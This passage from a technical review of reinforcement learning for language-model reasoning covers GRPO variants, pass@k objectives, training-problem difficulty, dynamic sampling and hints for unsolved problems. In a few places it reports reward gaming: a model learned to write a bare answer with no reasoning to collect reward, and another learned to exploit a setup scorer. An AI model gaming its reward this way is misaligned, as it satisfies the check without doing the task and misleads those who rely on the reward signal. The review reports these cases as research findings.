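| Differential smoothing | 37.7% | 73.8% | 68.3% |
| F-GRPO | 38.6% | 70.3% | 63.3% |

F-GRPO improved on ordinary GRPO in every column without sampling more answers. On mathematics, it matched the pass@256 of GRPO with groups of 32, which needs four times as many samples. It also helped with other models and RL methods. Across nine combinations of model and method, it raised pass@256 on mathematics by 0.3 to 8.1 points and never lowered average pass@1.

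However, much of the gain on mathematics may have come from smaller updates. F-GRPO reduces the average size of the advantages, so Plyusov and colleagues also ran GRPO with a learning rate lowered to match. This change alone produced 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO added to pass@256 on mathematics, but only 2 of the 7.4 points it added on the other tests, where the weighting itself seems to matter more.

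F-GRPO also at most restored what GRPO had lost. Its pass@256 was about the same as the starting model's on mathematics and still 7.4 points lower on the other tests. Differential smoothing, an earlier method, kept more of the starting model's pass@k at large k but had a slightly lower pass@1 on both kinds of test.

Groups of two had the highest pass@256 on mathematics of any method in the table, but their pass@1 was 1.1 points lower than that of groups of eight. This fits the earlier point that very small groups often change nothing. For improving pass@k at large k, reducing the group size may help more than changing the update rule.

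Plyusov and colleagues also used mazes with only one correct sequence of moves to test whether the losses came from models abandoning alternative solutions. GRPO still lowered pass@k early in training, even though there were no alternatives to abandon, so the model must have become worse at solving some mazes while improving at others. F-GRPO reduced this loss too. With γ = 0.5, its final pass@256 ranged from 75.9% to 96.5% across group sizes, compared with 67.3% to 76.9% for GRPO.

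### Rewarding the best of several answers

A third remedy changes the training goal from pass@1 to pass@K, where K is the number of attempts that training aims for and can differ from the k used in a test. An answer then earns credit for what it adds to a set of K answers, so another correct answer to an easy problem earns little credit.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) shows how several methods of this kind are related. The paper's own version, MaxPO, uses every possible set of K answers from the group. An answer's advantage is the average best reward in sets that include it, minus the average best reward in sets that don't.

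Three of the eight answers to 17 × 24 in the earlier group were correct. With K = 2, an answer's advantage is the average best reward of the pairs that include it minus the average for the pairs that don't. Every pair that includes a given correct answer has a best reward of 1, and 11 of the 21 pairs without it contain another correct answer, so its advantage is 1 − 11/21, or 0.48. For a given wrong answer, three of the seven pairs that include it contain a correct answer, as do 15 of the 21 pairs without it, so its advantage is 3/7 − 15/21, or −0.29.

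The next table compares the advantage of a correct answer under the three rules, scaled so that each rule gives an advantage of 1 to the only correct answer in a group of eight.

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO | F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 | MaxPO, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 |

GRPO gives more weight to a correct answer when correct answers are rare. MaxPO weights rare correct answers even more heavily, and it gives no signal when seven of the eight answers are correct, because every pair of answers already contains a correct one. A group with no correct answers gives no signal under any of the rules.

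Takashiro and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with K = 2 and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. They compared MaxPO with PKPO, an earlier method with the same goal. PKPO's advantages are never negative, whereas MaxPO subtracts a suitable average, which makes the updates less noisy. MaxPO's average pass@256 was 5.2% higher than PKPO's for Qwen and 2.4% higher for Llama. MaxPO also beat GRPO at moderate and large k, but GRPO was competitive at very small k.

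MaxPO needs no extra answers and adds little computation. Its main drawback is lower reliability on problems that the model already solves most of the time. Raising the success rate on a problem from 88% to 99% would help a user who sees one reply, but it would raise pass@2 only from 98.6% to 99.99%, so training for pass@2 only weakly rewards that improvement.

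## Which difficulty of training problem works best?

Training usually works best on problems that the model solves only some of the time. Within that range, harder problems often improve the model more, but training only on very hard ones can leave it no better than it started. Published results look more contradictory than they are because researchers define "medium" and "hard" differently.

### Easy, medium and hard sets

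*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sampled eight answers from the starting model for each training problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. It called a problem easy if all eight answers were correct, medium if one to seven were, and hard if none were. It then ran GRPO separately on the easy, medium and hard problems, with groups of eight answers. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

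| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.91 | 36.13 | 21.30 |
| Full set | 37.63 | 46.68 | 20.81 |
| Easy | 33.57 | 42.99 | 20.80 |
| Medium | 38.08 | 47.64 | 21.29 |
| Hard | 31.88 | 35.45 | 19.74 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 11.24 points lower after training on hard problems than after training on the full set. Training on hard problems left it less than a point below its starting score, so most of the gap reflects a failure to learn rather than a decline. The DeepSeek model didn't improve with any set, so its results provide little evidence about which difficulty is best.

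The medium set's lead over the full set is too small to rely on. The 7-billion-parameter model solved one more of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME when trained on the medium set, and that problem accounts for 0.67 of the 0.96-point lead. The paper also reports two different averages for the smaller Qwen model trained on the full set, 37.63 and 36.67, which differ by as much as that lead. The result does show that leaving out both the easy and the hard problems did not hurt performance.

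The researchers also varied the number of attempts used to sort the problems. Training the larger Qwen model on problems it had solved within two, four or eight attempts produced average scores of 44.44, 44.72 and 47.64, respectively. Allowing more attempts added harder problems to the training set but also made it larger. Training on problems the model had not solved within one, two, four or eight attempts produced scores of 41.99, 39.18, 37.68 and 35.45. Moderately hard problems make up a large share of those a model fails once, but a small share of those it fails eight times.

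### What a single hard problem can do

The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each set. The model scored 64.0% on MATH-500 before training. After training, it averaged 66.3% with easy problems, 67.3% with medium ones and 63.5% with hard ones. Scores varied much more with the hard problems, from 48.0% to 71.4%.

Eight attempts were not enough to sort these problems accurately by difficulty. At the start of training, the model's average rewards were 0.70 to 0.88 on the easy problems and 0.59 to 0.81 on the medium ones, so the two sets overlapped. The problem labeled hard that led to 71.4% started at 0.43, so it was not really hard. The model never earned a reward on three other problems labeled hard, and training on them barely changed it.

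Training on some hard problems made the model worse by reinforcing a bad way of getting the reward. On one geometry problem, the model sometimes wrote the correct answer, 40, with no reasoning. RL reinforced this, and the average length of its answers fell from 511 tokens to 46 over 58 steps, while its MATH-500 score fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Other problems had wrong reference answers. In one, the task is to find the total cost of pills taken over 14 days, but the reference answer, 41, is the cost for a single day. A model that reasons correctly will always fail such a problem, so choosing problems with low success rates also tends to pick out those with errors.

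To look for internal causes, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features. They trained it on the model that had learned from the full set, then applied the same autoencoder to models trained on each difficulty level. Training on medium problems strengthened many features linked to reasoning, such as those active on words that introduce a conclusion, and weakened few. Training on easy problems mainly strengthened features for direct calculation and short answers. Training on hard problems weakened more reasoning features than training on easy or medium ones, and many of the features it strengthened responded to surface details, such as the letters that label points in a diagram.

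This fits the test scores, but it doesn't show that the weakened features caused the poor results. Using the features to guide training raised the smaller model's average to 38.40. That method also gave rewards to groups that would otherwise have had no signal, so the gain could have come from that instead.

### The case for the hardest problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They asked which problems a developer should pay to have annotated if the budget covers only 10% of them. They sampled five answers to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and ranked the problems by success rate. They then trained on the easiest 10%, the hardest 10%, 10% from around the median, or a random 10%. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with one problem and eight answers per step.

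The table shows the gain in test accuracy in percentage points, followed by the share of steps with a mixed group (one with both correct and incorrect answers).

| Training problems | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 3.5 (3.7%) | 8.3 (7.8%) | 14.9 (6.6%) | 36.5 (20.9%) |
| Median | 26.7 (24.5%) | 24.3 (18.9%) | 28.5 (23.3%) | 39.4 (42.0%) |
| Random | 29.5 (19.0%) | 34.9 (18.4%) | 36.2 (21.5%) | 39.4 (39.3%) |
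| Hardest | 34.2 (34.1%) | 39.4 (29.5%) | 37.3 (40.2%) | 40.3 (55.2%) |

Training on the hardest problems gave every model its largest gain and also produced the most mixed groups. The number of mixed groups doesn't fully explain the gains, because for the first three models random selection produced slightly fewer mixed groups than the median problems did and still gave larger gains. For Phi-4 and Llama, random selection was nearly as good as choosing the hardest problems.

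The other evidence is weaker. On a task about tracking objects as people swap them, training on the hardest problems also gave the largest gains, but 10% of that training set is only about 12 problems. Pikus and colleagues also report that only the model trained on the hardest problems improved on part of the 2025 AIME, where it solved six of the 15 questions with eight attempts at each, up from five before training.

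### Rarely solved and never solved

The two "hard" sets don't divide neatly into problems that the model rarely solved and problems that it never solved, so this distinction may not explain the conflicting results. In a related test, 34% to 41% of GSM8K problems had success rates below 25%, which means at most one correct answer in five. Many of the hardest 10% of GSM8K problems therefore probably had no correct answers, like the hard problems from MATH.

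The problems differed in how often the models solved them once training began. Roughly a third of the groups from the hardest GSM8K problems were mixed, so the models must have been solving them fairly often. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points, so it can't have started above 61%, which is low for a model of its size on grade-school problems. Training probably taught it, in part, to finish its answers or put them in the required format, which would have made many "unsolved" problems solvable at once. Such a simple fix is less likely to work for competition problems that a specialised mathematics model fails eight times.

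The two studies are therefore compatible if hard problems help when the model soon begins to solve them. This is an interpretation, because neither study trained separately on problems the model rarely solved and problems it never solved. The closest evidence is from the MATH sets, where adding problems that the model solved only once or twice in eight attempts seemed to help.

Difficulty matters less when the training sets are broad. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on an easy, a medium or a hard dataset. Its average score on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 52.3 to 53.5 with the easy dataset, 54.3 with the medium one and 53.7 with the hard one. The three scores are close, and the datasets differ in more than difficulty.

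A mixture may be better than any single level. In *Table-r1*, Jin, Xin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about tables by writing short programs. They called a question easy if the model's program gave the right answer, medium if it ran but gave a wrong answer, and hard if it didn't run. Training on one level at a time did worse than training on a shuffled mixture of all three, which reached 76.5%. Leaving out the hard questions gave 75.5%, so they added little.

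### Moving from easier to harder problems

The best difficulty can also change during training. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, tested this by changing how much each problem counted while keeping the training problems the same. They divided the advantages by √p to favour hard problems or by √(1−p) to favour easy ones, where p is the fraction of sampled answers to a problem that are correct. Ordinary GRPO gives the same total weight to a group with one correct answer out of eight as to a group with seven. The version that favours hard problems gives the first group about 2.6 times as much weight as the second.

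Favouring easy problems produced the fastest early rise in correct training answers, but favouring hard problems did better later. In the final tests, the version that favoured hard problems was best on the 2025 AIME, while the one that favoured easy problems had a slight lead in pass@1 on two easier benchmarks. Yu and colleagues then shifted weight from easy to hard problems as the average reward rose. With this shift and smaller updates towards correct answers early in training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 78.3% pass@1 on MATH, compared with 76.5% under GRPO. Their separate tests suggest that the shift in difficulty produced most of the pass@1 gain.

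Li and colleagues, whose measurements of success rates on individual GSM8K problems are described in an earlier section, also tried training on progressively harder problems. At each step, the model sampled eight answers per problem, and only problems whose number of correct answers fell within the current band contributed to the update. The five bands were 5–7, 4–6, 3–5, 2–4 and 1–3 correct answers. Training moved to the next band when accuracy on a separate set of 128 problems stopped improving. The table shows average test accuracy over three random seeds.

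| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.44% |
| Problems in a fixed order from easy to hard | 65.22% |
| Always the medium band (3–5 correct) | 64.49% |
| Staged training up to the fourth band (2–4 correct) | 65.91% |
| The same, plus 100 updates in the fifth band (1–3 correct) | 64.05% |

Staying with medium problems was no better than ordinary GRPO, although it guaranteed a mixed group for every update. Moving one difficulty band harder beat both in all three seeds, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. The scoring favored the other methods, because each was credited with its best test score at any point in training, while the researchers chose the staged model without looking at test scores. The staged model's advantage over the fixed order is less certain, because in one seed it was only 0.23 points, or three test problems.

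Switching to problems two bands harder lowered accuracy in every seed, by 1.3 to 2.2 points. Some decline would be unsurprising, since the researchers started this stage from the best model of the previous one. But in the one run they describe in detail, accuracy also fell from 52.2% to 45.1% on separate problems from the fifth band, the band the model was training on. Every group in this band was mixed, so a lack of signal can't be the cause. One possible cause is that correct answers to harder problems more often come from faulty reasoning.

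### Filtering before training

The simplest way to control difficulty is to sample several answers to each problem from the starting model and drop problems where the share of correct answers falls outside a chosen range. Estimating that share accurately takes many samples. Li and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 7,473 problems, about 239,000 in total, which is four times as many as one pass of training generates with eight answers per problem. Sampling only eight answers for the filter would take less compute, but it often isn't enough to distinguish problems the model rarely solves from those it can't solve.

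The measurements also go out of date. By step 5,500 of the fixed easy-to-hard run, the model solved the next 500 problems 56% of the time, compared with the 40% average measured before training. The fixed order still gave the second-best result in the table, so an outdated estimate can be good enough for ordering problems. Permanently removing hard problems is riskier, because the model might have learned to solve some of them later.

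### Replacing uniform groups during training

*DAPO* (2025) avoids outdated measurements by checking each group as the model produces it, a procedure called dynamic sampling:

1. The model samples a group of answers for each problem in a batch.
2. The trainer discards every group in which all answers are right or all are wrong.
3. The model samples groups for more problems until the batch is full of mixed groups.
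4. The trainer updates the model on the full batch.

Without this procedure, fewer groups contribute to each update as the model improves. In Niu and colleagues' experiment, the share of mixed groups on the medium dataset fell from about 60% at the start of training to about 40% near the end. The share stayed nearly constant on the hard dataset, because the model began to solve some problems while it mastered others.

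Keeping only mixed groups requires extra sampling. If 60% of groups are mixed, the model must sample about 1.7 groups for each one kept, and at 40% it must sample 2.5. The increase can be much larger in practice. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports needing three to nine times the usual number of samples. Some of these were surplus, because the last round of sampling often produced more mixed groups than the batch could hold. The developers saved the extra groups for the next batch.

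Other developers have changed the procedure to reduce the cost:

- *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), a model that writes hardware designs, uses the share of mixed groups so far to decide how many problems to sample. If it needs 100 more groups and half of recent groups were mixed, it samples 200 problems.
- *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a model for business use, does no extra sampling. Its trainer discards the uniform groups, then repeats the remaining problems with the highest success rates until the batch divides evenly into smaller batches of, for example, 64. If 300 problems remain, it repeats 20 of them to make 320. This rule slightly favours easier problems.

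*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, recommends dynamic sampling above DAPO's other changes for mathematics. *DAPO* reports that training with dynamic sampling reached the same performance sooner. The evidence on final accuracy is mixed. DAPO scored 0.3 to 1.3 points lower than GRPO with each of Niu and colleagues' three datasets, but higher in their main experiments on a larger collection. DAPO includes three other changes, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of dynamic sampling.

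*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) tested dynamic sampling separately and found that it held back accuracy after about 75 steps. The paper's explanation is that dynamic sampling can remove the correct answers to a problem and leave only the poor ones. DAPO's rule can't do this, because it keeps or discards all the answers in a group together.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises a more theoretical objection. On a hard problem, a correct answer nearly always belongs to a group that also contains wrong answers, but a wrong answer usually belongs to a group that is entirely wrong. Discarding groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong therefore hardly changes the average advantage of correct answers, but it greatly increases the average penalty for wrong ones, by about fifteen times with groups of eight and a success rate of 1%. The paper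 concludes that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has sampled more than to repeat rare correct ones.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the averages alone. The advantages in every mixed group sum to zero whether or not the trainer discards other groups, so the total weight on correct answers equals the total weight on wrong ones. The average penalty is larger only because discarding groups removes many wrong answers whose advantage was zero.

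*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) identifies a more serious limitation of DAPO, which samples the same number of answers for every problem and so discards most groups from hard problems and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. Reinforce-Ada samples more answers to harder problems, so each is more likely to get at least one correct answer. Using larger groups for every problem has a similar effect but takes more compute. When Niu and colleagues raised GRPO's group size from 4 to 8 and then 16, the average score rose from 54.1 to 54.3 and then 55.4.

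### Predicting difficulty cheaply

Dynamic sampling has to generate a group of answers before it can tell whether the group is useful. Some methods try to predict this first. GRESO skips some problems before sampling, based on how likely it estimates they are to be uninformative. Niu and colleagues warn that it may skip useful problems too. Pikus and colleagues describe another method, which favours problems of moderate predicted difficulty and reuses recent answers. Across six combinations of model and dataset, it reached a target score 25% to 65% faster than ordinary GRPO.

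A trainer could plausibly predict how problem difficulty will change during training, because problems mostly keep their order of difficulty as a model improves. The trainer could sample new answers to a small share of the problems, measure how much easier they had become, and adjust the estimates for the rest. The estimates would still need regular correction, since individual problems can change rank considerably even when the overall order is stable.

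## What can be done about problems the model never solves?

Filtering and dynamic sampling drop every problem for which a model samples no correct answer, and those problems can make up much of a training set. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half the problems in a widely used mathematics collection, even with 32 attempts at each. For the model to learn from the rest, a trainer has to make success more likely or reward partial success.

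Problems that a model seems never to solve are usually ones it solves very rarely. Qu and colleagues built a training set from problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, but when they retested the model, it solved them 0.57% of the time on average. A problem with that success rate has a 48% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. Ordinary RL on these problems alone raised the average to 13.6%, so a remedy has to beat that figure.

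### Changing the training settings

The easiest option is to adjust the training procedure. In the 2023 work where they proved the vanishing-gradient theorem, Razin and colleagues found that none of three such adjustments was an adequate fix: a higher learning rate, a temperature setting, and an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability more evenly over possible next tokens.

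Qu and colleagues got similar results with a modern model. An entropy bonus made hardly any more problems solvable than ordinary RL did, and the model's entropy rose early in training until its answers were close to random. Raising the upper clipping limit, so that rare correct answers could have a larger effect, also increased entropy but didn't help the model solve more problems. Their explanation is that one large step towards a rare answer takes probability away from the tokens the model prefers, but isn't enough to make the rare answer likely.

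Training for pass@k did worse than ordinary RL, and its results got worse as k increased. These objectives still need at least one correct answer in the group, and when there is one, they shrink the gap between its reward and the rewards of the wrong answers.

### A short phase of supervised fine-tuning

Razin and colleagues found that SFT before RL worked better than any of the settings they tried, and that it needn't take much data. On some datasets, RL after SFT on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the final reward (not of the improvement) that it reached after SFT on all of them. Their small models often just continued the input text, which a few examples can correct.

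Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions to problems the model fails can make it worse at competition mathematics. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on reference solutions to problems it had failed 64 times, and its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 46.5% to 6.0%. RL then raised the score to only 26.6%, while RL without SFT reached 56.0%.

Qu and colleagues also found that SFT on human-written solutions hurt performance. With many passes over the solutions, the model memorised them and its answers lost their variety. With few passes, it could no longer write reliably in either its own style or the style of the solutions. They also tried training on examples that began with part of a human solution and ended with the model's own successful continuation. This did less damage, but the model scored 5.1% on the hard problems, compared with 13.6% from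 ordinary RL.

SFT can work on a hard task when the examples come from another language model. In a blog post, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report that examples from a stronger model helped a small model with graph puzzles it couldn't otherwise solve, but they warn that this biases later RL towards the examples. Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown examples also came from a language model, and they helped too. Polished human solutions make poor examples, probably because they leave out the trial and error that these models rely on.

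### Adding easier problems

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) used the same puzzles to test what works without SFT. Each puzzle lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, and the model has to write the path from the centre to the end of one branch. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved puzzles with ten branches of ten nodes each.

They compared an ordinary method, Dr. GRPO, with three that are meant to extract more information from sparse rewards:

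- **VinePPO** has the model finish its answer several times from before and after each step, and credits the step with the change in average reward.
- **Rewarding Progress** does the same, but a different model, called the prover, finishes the answers.
- **Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning** trains the model to get at least one of several answers right, which should encourage variety.

All four stayed at zero. But they all worked on puzzles with three branches of three nodes, where the model started at about 20%, so a simple coding error probably doesn't explain the failures.

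VinePPO derives its dense, per-step rewards from final rewards. If no continuation ever succeeds, the estimated value is zero before and after every step, so every step's reward is zero. Rewarding Progress also gave zero reward at every step when its prover couldn't solve the puzzles. Prakash and Buvanesh then supplied provers that solved 65% and 85% of them. About half or more of the steps now received a nonzero reward, but the model still learned nothing and often filled its answers with repeated characters. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the model, since a step that helps a capable prover may not help a model that can't continue from it. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed because it penalised wrong answers very heavily when nearly all answers were wrong.

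Adding easier puzzles to the training set, in equal proportions, did work with plain Dr. GRPO, but only if they were the right ones.

| Easier puzzles added | Did the model learn the hard puzzles? | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Yes | Search that carried over to larger graphs |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No | Try two branches, then answer |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No | Look up the answer in the list of connections, with no backtracking |
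| All three kinds | Yes | Solve every kind of puzzle in the mixture |

In the two failures, the model learned shortcuts that work only on small graphs. It is hard to tell in advance which problems will lead to such shortcuts, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding every easier version available.

The prover with 65% accuracy had trained only on puzzles with five branches of five nodes, so most of the ability to solve the hard puzzles came from practice on smaller ones.

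In Qu and colleagues' experiments, adding easy mathematics problems instead lowered success on hard ones. After training on 256 hard problems alone, the model's success rate on them was 13.6%. The rate was 8.2% when the training set also included 256 problems that the model initially solved about 30% of the time, and 2.2% when it included about 1,000 of them. Qu and colleagues call this ray interference. Problems that already earn rewards produce most of the gradient, so updates to the shared weights mainly favor those problems. In a test with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. The paper is inconsistent about whether a related easy problem slightly sped up learning or slowed it down.

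Some of the loss may have occurred simply because hard problems made up only a fifth of the largest mixture. Either way, the two results are compatible, because one search procedure solves all the graph puzzles, while two competition problems may have no useful step in common. Adding about 1,000 easy problems also raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME to 61.9%, compared with 49.6% after training on hard problems alone.

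### Rewarding partial progress

Clay and colleagues reached 92.2% with a dense reward, but only 10.2% with a sparse one, on the AIME problem of counting the integer pairs (x, y) from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so there are two families of solutions, with 67 and 51 pairs. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

A 32-billion-parameter language model read each answer and gave credit for five milestones:

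| Milestone | Credit |
|---|---|
| Starting a valid algebraic approach | 0.05 |
| Finding the relationships between x and y | 0.05 |
| Applying the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Counting the pairs in at least one family | 0.15 |
| Subtracting the pair counted twice | 0.25 |

The correct answer earned a reward of 1. An answer of 118, which results from forgetting the last step, earned 0.6. Later milestones earned more so that the model wouldn't learn to stop at the early ones. Responses that repeated the same steps without reaching 117 lost 0.3, and those without a properly marked final answer lost 0.5.

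This reward worked where VinePPO's failed because it didn't depend on the model reaching the right answer. The judge could reward a correct factorisation even if the rest of the solution was wrong. Clay and colleagues' model also had an easier start, since it already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. Their results support this only when the behaviour is not too rare at the start. On the film-quotation task, they gave higher rewards to answers that needed fewer single-character edits to match the target. With this reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose from 0.48% to 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the sparse reward, and Qwen2-1.5B's rose from 0.31% to 7.0%. The unmodified Qwen3-8B, which had never produced the target in 10,000 samples, stayed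 at zero, as did every model trained against the target beforehand.

One of those failures shows how partial credit can stall training. On the AIME problem, the model trained against the correct answer climbed to an average reward of about 0.6, which is the reward for answering 118, and stopped improving. If it had settled on that answer, its groups would have had almost no variation to learn from. On the film quotation, SFT had made one copy of Qwen3-1.7B more likely to produce the target. That copy also did worse with the dense reward than with the sparse one, probably because a near match received almost as much reward as an exact one.

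A dense reward also has to be accurate, which in mathematics seems to require a correct reference solution. Xiang and colleagues had language models score answers from 1 to 5, then measured how often wrong answers scored above 3 and how often right answers scored below 4. The table shows the average of these two error rates, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Judge | Correct reference | No reference | Reference for another problem |
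|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 48.6% | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 17.8% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 18.2% | 38.5% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 9.7% | 8.2% | 10.0% |

Once the judge was above a minimum size, the reference mattered much more than the choice of judge. These figures measure whether judges can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is easier than ranking wrong answers by how much progress they make.

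### Starting from part of a solution

Another approach puts the opening of a known solution in the prompt and asks the model to finish it. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the first half of a solution, and the same chance of completing it from there. It will solve the whole problem once in a million attempts, but once in a thousand with the first half in the prompt. But the model must eventually solve problems without this help, and RL never trains it to write the part in the prompt.

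Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, gave the model partial solutions as hints and shortened them in stages. They took 26,000 hard mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, added the first half of the solution to each prompt, and kept the problems that the model still solved in at most four of eight attempts. After 100 training steps, they cut the hint to a quarter of the solution for another 1,900 steps. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five benchmarks, tested without hints, rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. Keeping the longer hint throughout gave 60.3%, and adding a final training stage without hints did not improve the results.

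These gains are measured against the starting model, so they include whatever RL would have achieved on the same problems without hints. Li and colleagues found that training on hard problems without hints also improved pass@k, but much more slowly. With 32 attempts per problem, the number of unsolved AIME problems fell from five to two for 2024 and from six to three for 2025, though a few of the newly solved problems could be due to luck.

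Qu and colleagues' method, POPE, trains the model in a single stage. For each hard problem, they tried openings of different lengths from a human solution and chose the shortest one from which the starting model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half the hard prompts in training included the opening. The table shows results without hints. Its hard problems are the ones used in training, while AIME and HMMT (another school competition) are separate tests.

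| Training problems | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard, with hints, and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Hints helped most where easy problems would otherwise have crowded out the hard ones. On hard problems alone, hints raised pass@1 by only two points but pass@16 by almost ten, so the model succeeded on a wider range of problems. The gains on the separate tests were smaller and uneven, and hints made no difference on the AIME when the mixture included easy problems.

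Qu and colleagues think that training with openings also helps the model solve problems without them because a reasoning model often restates the opening, checks it and goes back over earlier steps. It therefore practises from positions that it could also reach alone. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or mentioning the opening. It then solved more problems with an opening and fewer without one. This fits their explanation, although the changed instruction may have affected the answers in other ways.

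Shan Yang's comparison of released models, described earlier, gives a less favourable picture of hints. It included QuestA and KnowRL, a model whose developers added hints about relevant knowledge to about four in five training prompts. On the main physics set and MATH-500 together, QuestA reliably solved one problem that its starting model had got wrong all eight times, and KnowRL solved three such problems. On a harder physics set, they did better than the other 18 models. They solved 19 such problems there, and 13 of those successes held up on a closer reading of the answers. But KnowRL trained on QuestA's problems, so their lead may come from the problems rather than the hints. QuestA also scored 7 points below its starting model on MATH-500. Both models trained on mathematics, so physics is a demanding test of how far the benefit of hints carries over to other subjects.

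### Supplying the physics

Yang also trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to test whether RL can make a model retain knowledge it is given. The knowledge was the physical setup of a problem, meaning which principle applies and which quantities matter, before any algebra. The training set included 160 hard problems, of which the starting model solved at most 16 when given eight attempts at each.

Ordinary RL raised the average score on 87 separate hard problems from 16% to 26%, mainly because the model finished more of its answers. Yang compared this with five ways of supplying the setup:

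| How the model received the setup | Score on new problems compared with ordinary RL |
|---|---|
| A hint in the prompt | 1 point higher (95% interval −1 to 3) |
| A complete derivation by a teacher model | 5 points lower (−8 to −3) |
| A written section on the setup | 3 points lower (−5 to −1) |
| SFT that taught it to begin with questions about the setup | No better than the starting model |
| A separate reward for a correct setup | Not measurable, because the model learned to exploit the scorer |

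The methods changed the model in training, but none was shown to help on new problems more than ordinary RL did. The teacher's derivations raised the success rate on the problems they covered from 12% to 59%, and after supervised fine-tuning, 99% of answers began with questions.

In a related test, Yang trained the model repeatedly on 60 hard problems. The model's success rate on those problems rose from 10% to 28%, but it did not improve on 293 other hard problems or on the separate test set. Reward seemed to help mainly on the problems for which the model received it.

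The experiment was small, with at most 60 updates, about two visits to each problem and one run per method. It could have detected a gain a third as large as ordinary RL's, but not a much smaller one. Qu and colleagues found that help did carry over somewhat to new mathematics problems, so Yang's result is better evidence that a little help isn't enough than that help never carries over.

### Preparing a model before ordinary RL

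Xiang and colleagues' ExpRL uses reference solutions in a mid-training stage without showing them to the model being trained. The model answers hard problems from the ordinary prompt, and a judge compares each answer with the reference. The judge is a copy of the starting model and only has to recognise progress, not solve the problem. One version of the method scores the complete answer, while the other scores it after each section and rewards sections that raise the score. After 230 steps of this, the model trains for 500 more using ordinary RL with a 0/1 reward.

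The table averages the paper's results on four competition benchmarks. The GRPO row is for a model trained with a 0/1 reward in both stages.

| First stage | pass@1 after first stage | pass@16 after first stage | pass@1 after ordinary RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.5% | 68.4% | Not tested |
| SFT on reference solutions | 4.8% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| GRPO | 44.0% | 69.0% | 48.2% |
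| ExpRL, complete answers | 46.4% | 71.0% | 51.9% |
| ExpRL, section by section | 46.6% | 70.3% | 51.3% |

ExpRL improved later RL by three to four points over GRPO. The gain in pass@16 was only about two points, modest for a method meant to widen the range of problems a model can solve, and there are no results at much larger k to show whether it did. However, the number of training problems with no correct answers fell fastest with the section-by-section version. Both stages used problems from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show how well the preparation would work for RL on a different collection.

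In a second experiment, a 4-billion-parameter judge trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science and programming. Average pass@1 on mathematics rose from 15.4% to 31.0%, compared with 24.9% for GRPO. On programming, GRPO scored much higher, 55.0% against 41.9%. A program can test code by running it, so a judge's assessment of partial progress adds little there.

### Choosing a remedy

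A trainer can often tell why the model fails a problem by reading its failed attempts and testing it on easier versions. The reference answer may be wrong or the token limit too low, and fixing either requires no new method.

| What the model does | Likely obstacle | Remedy to try |
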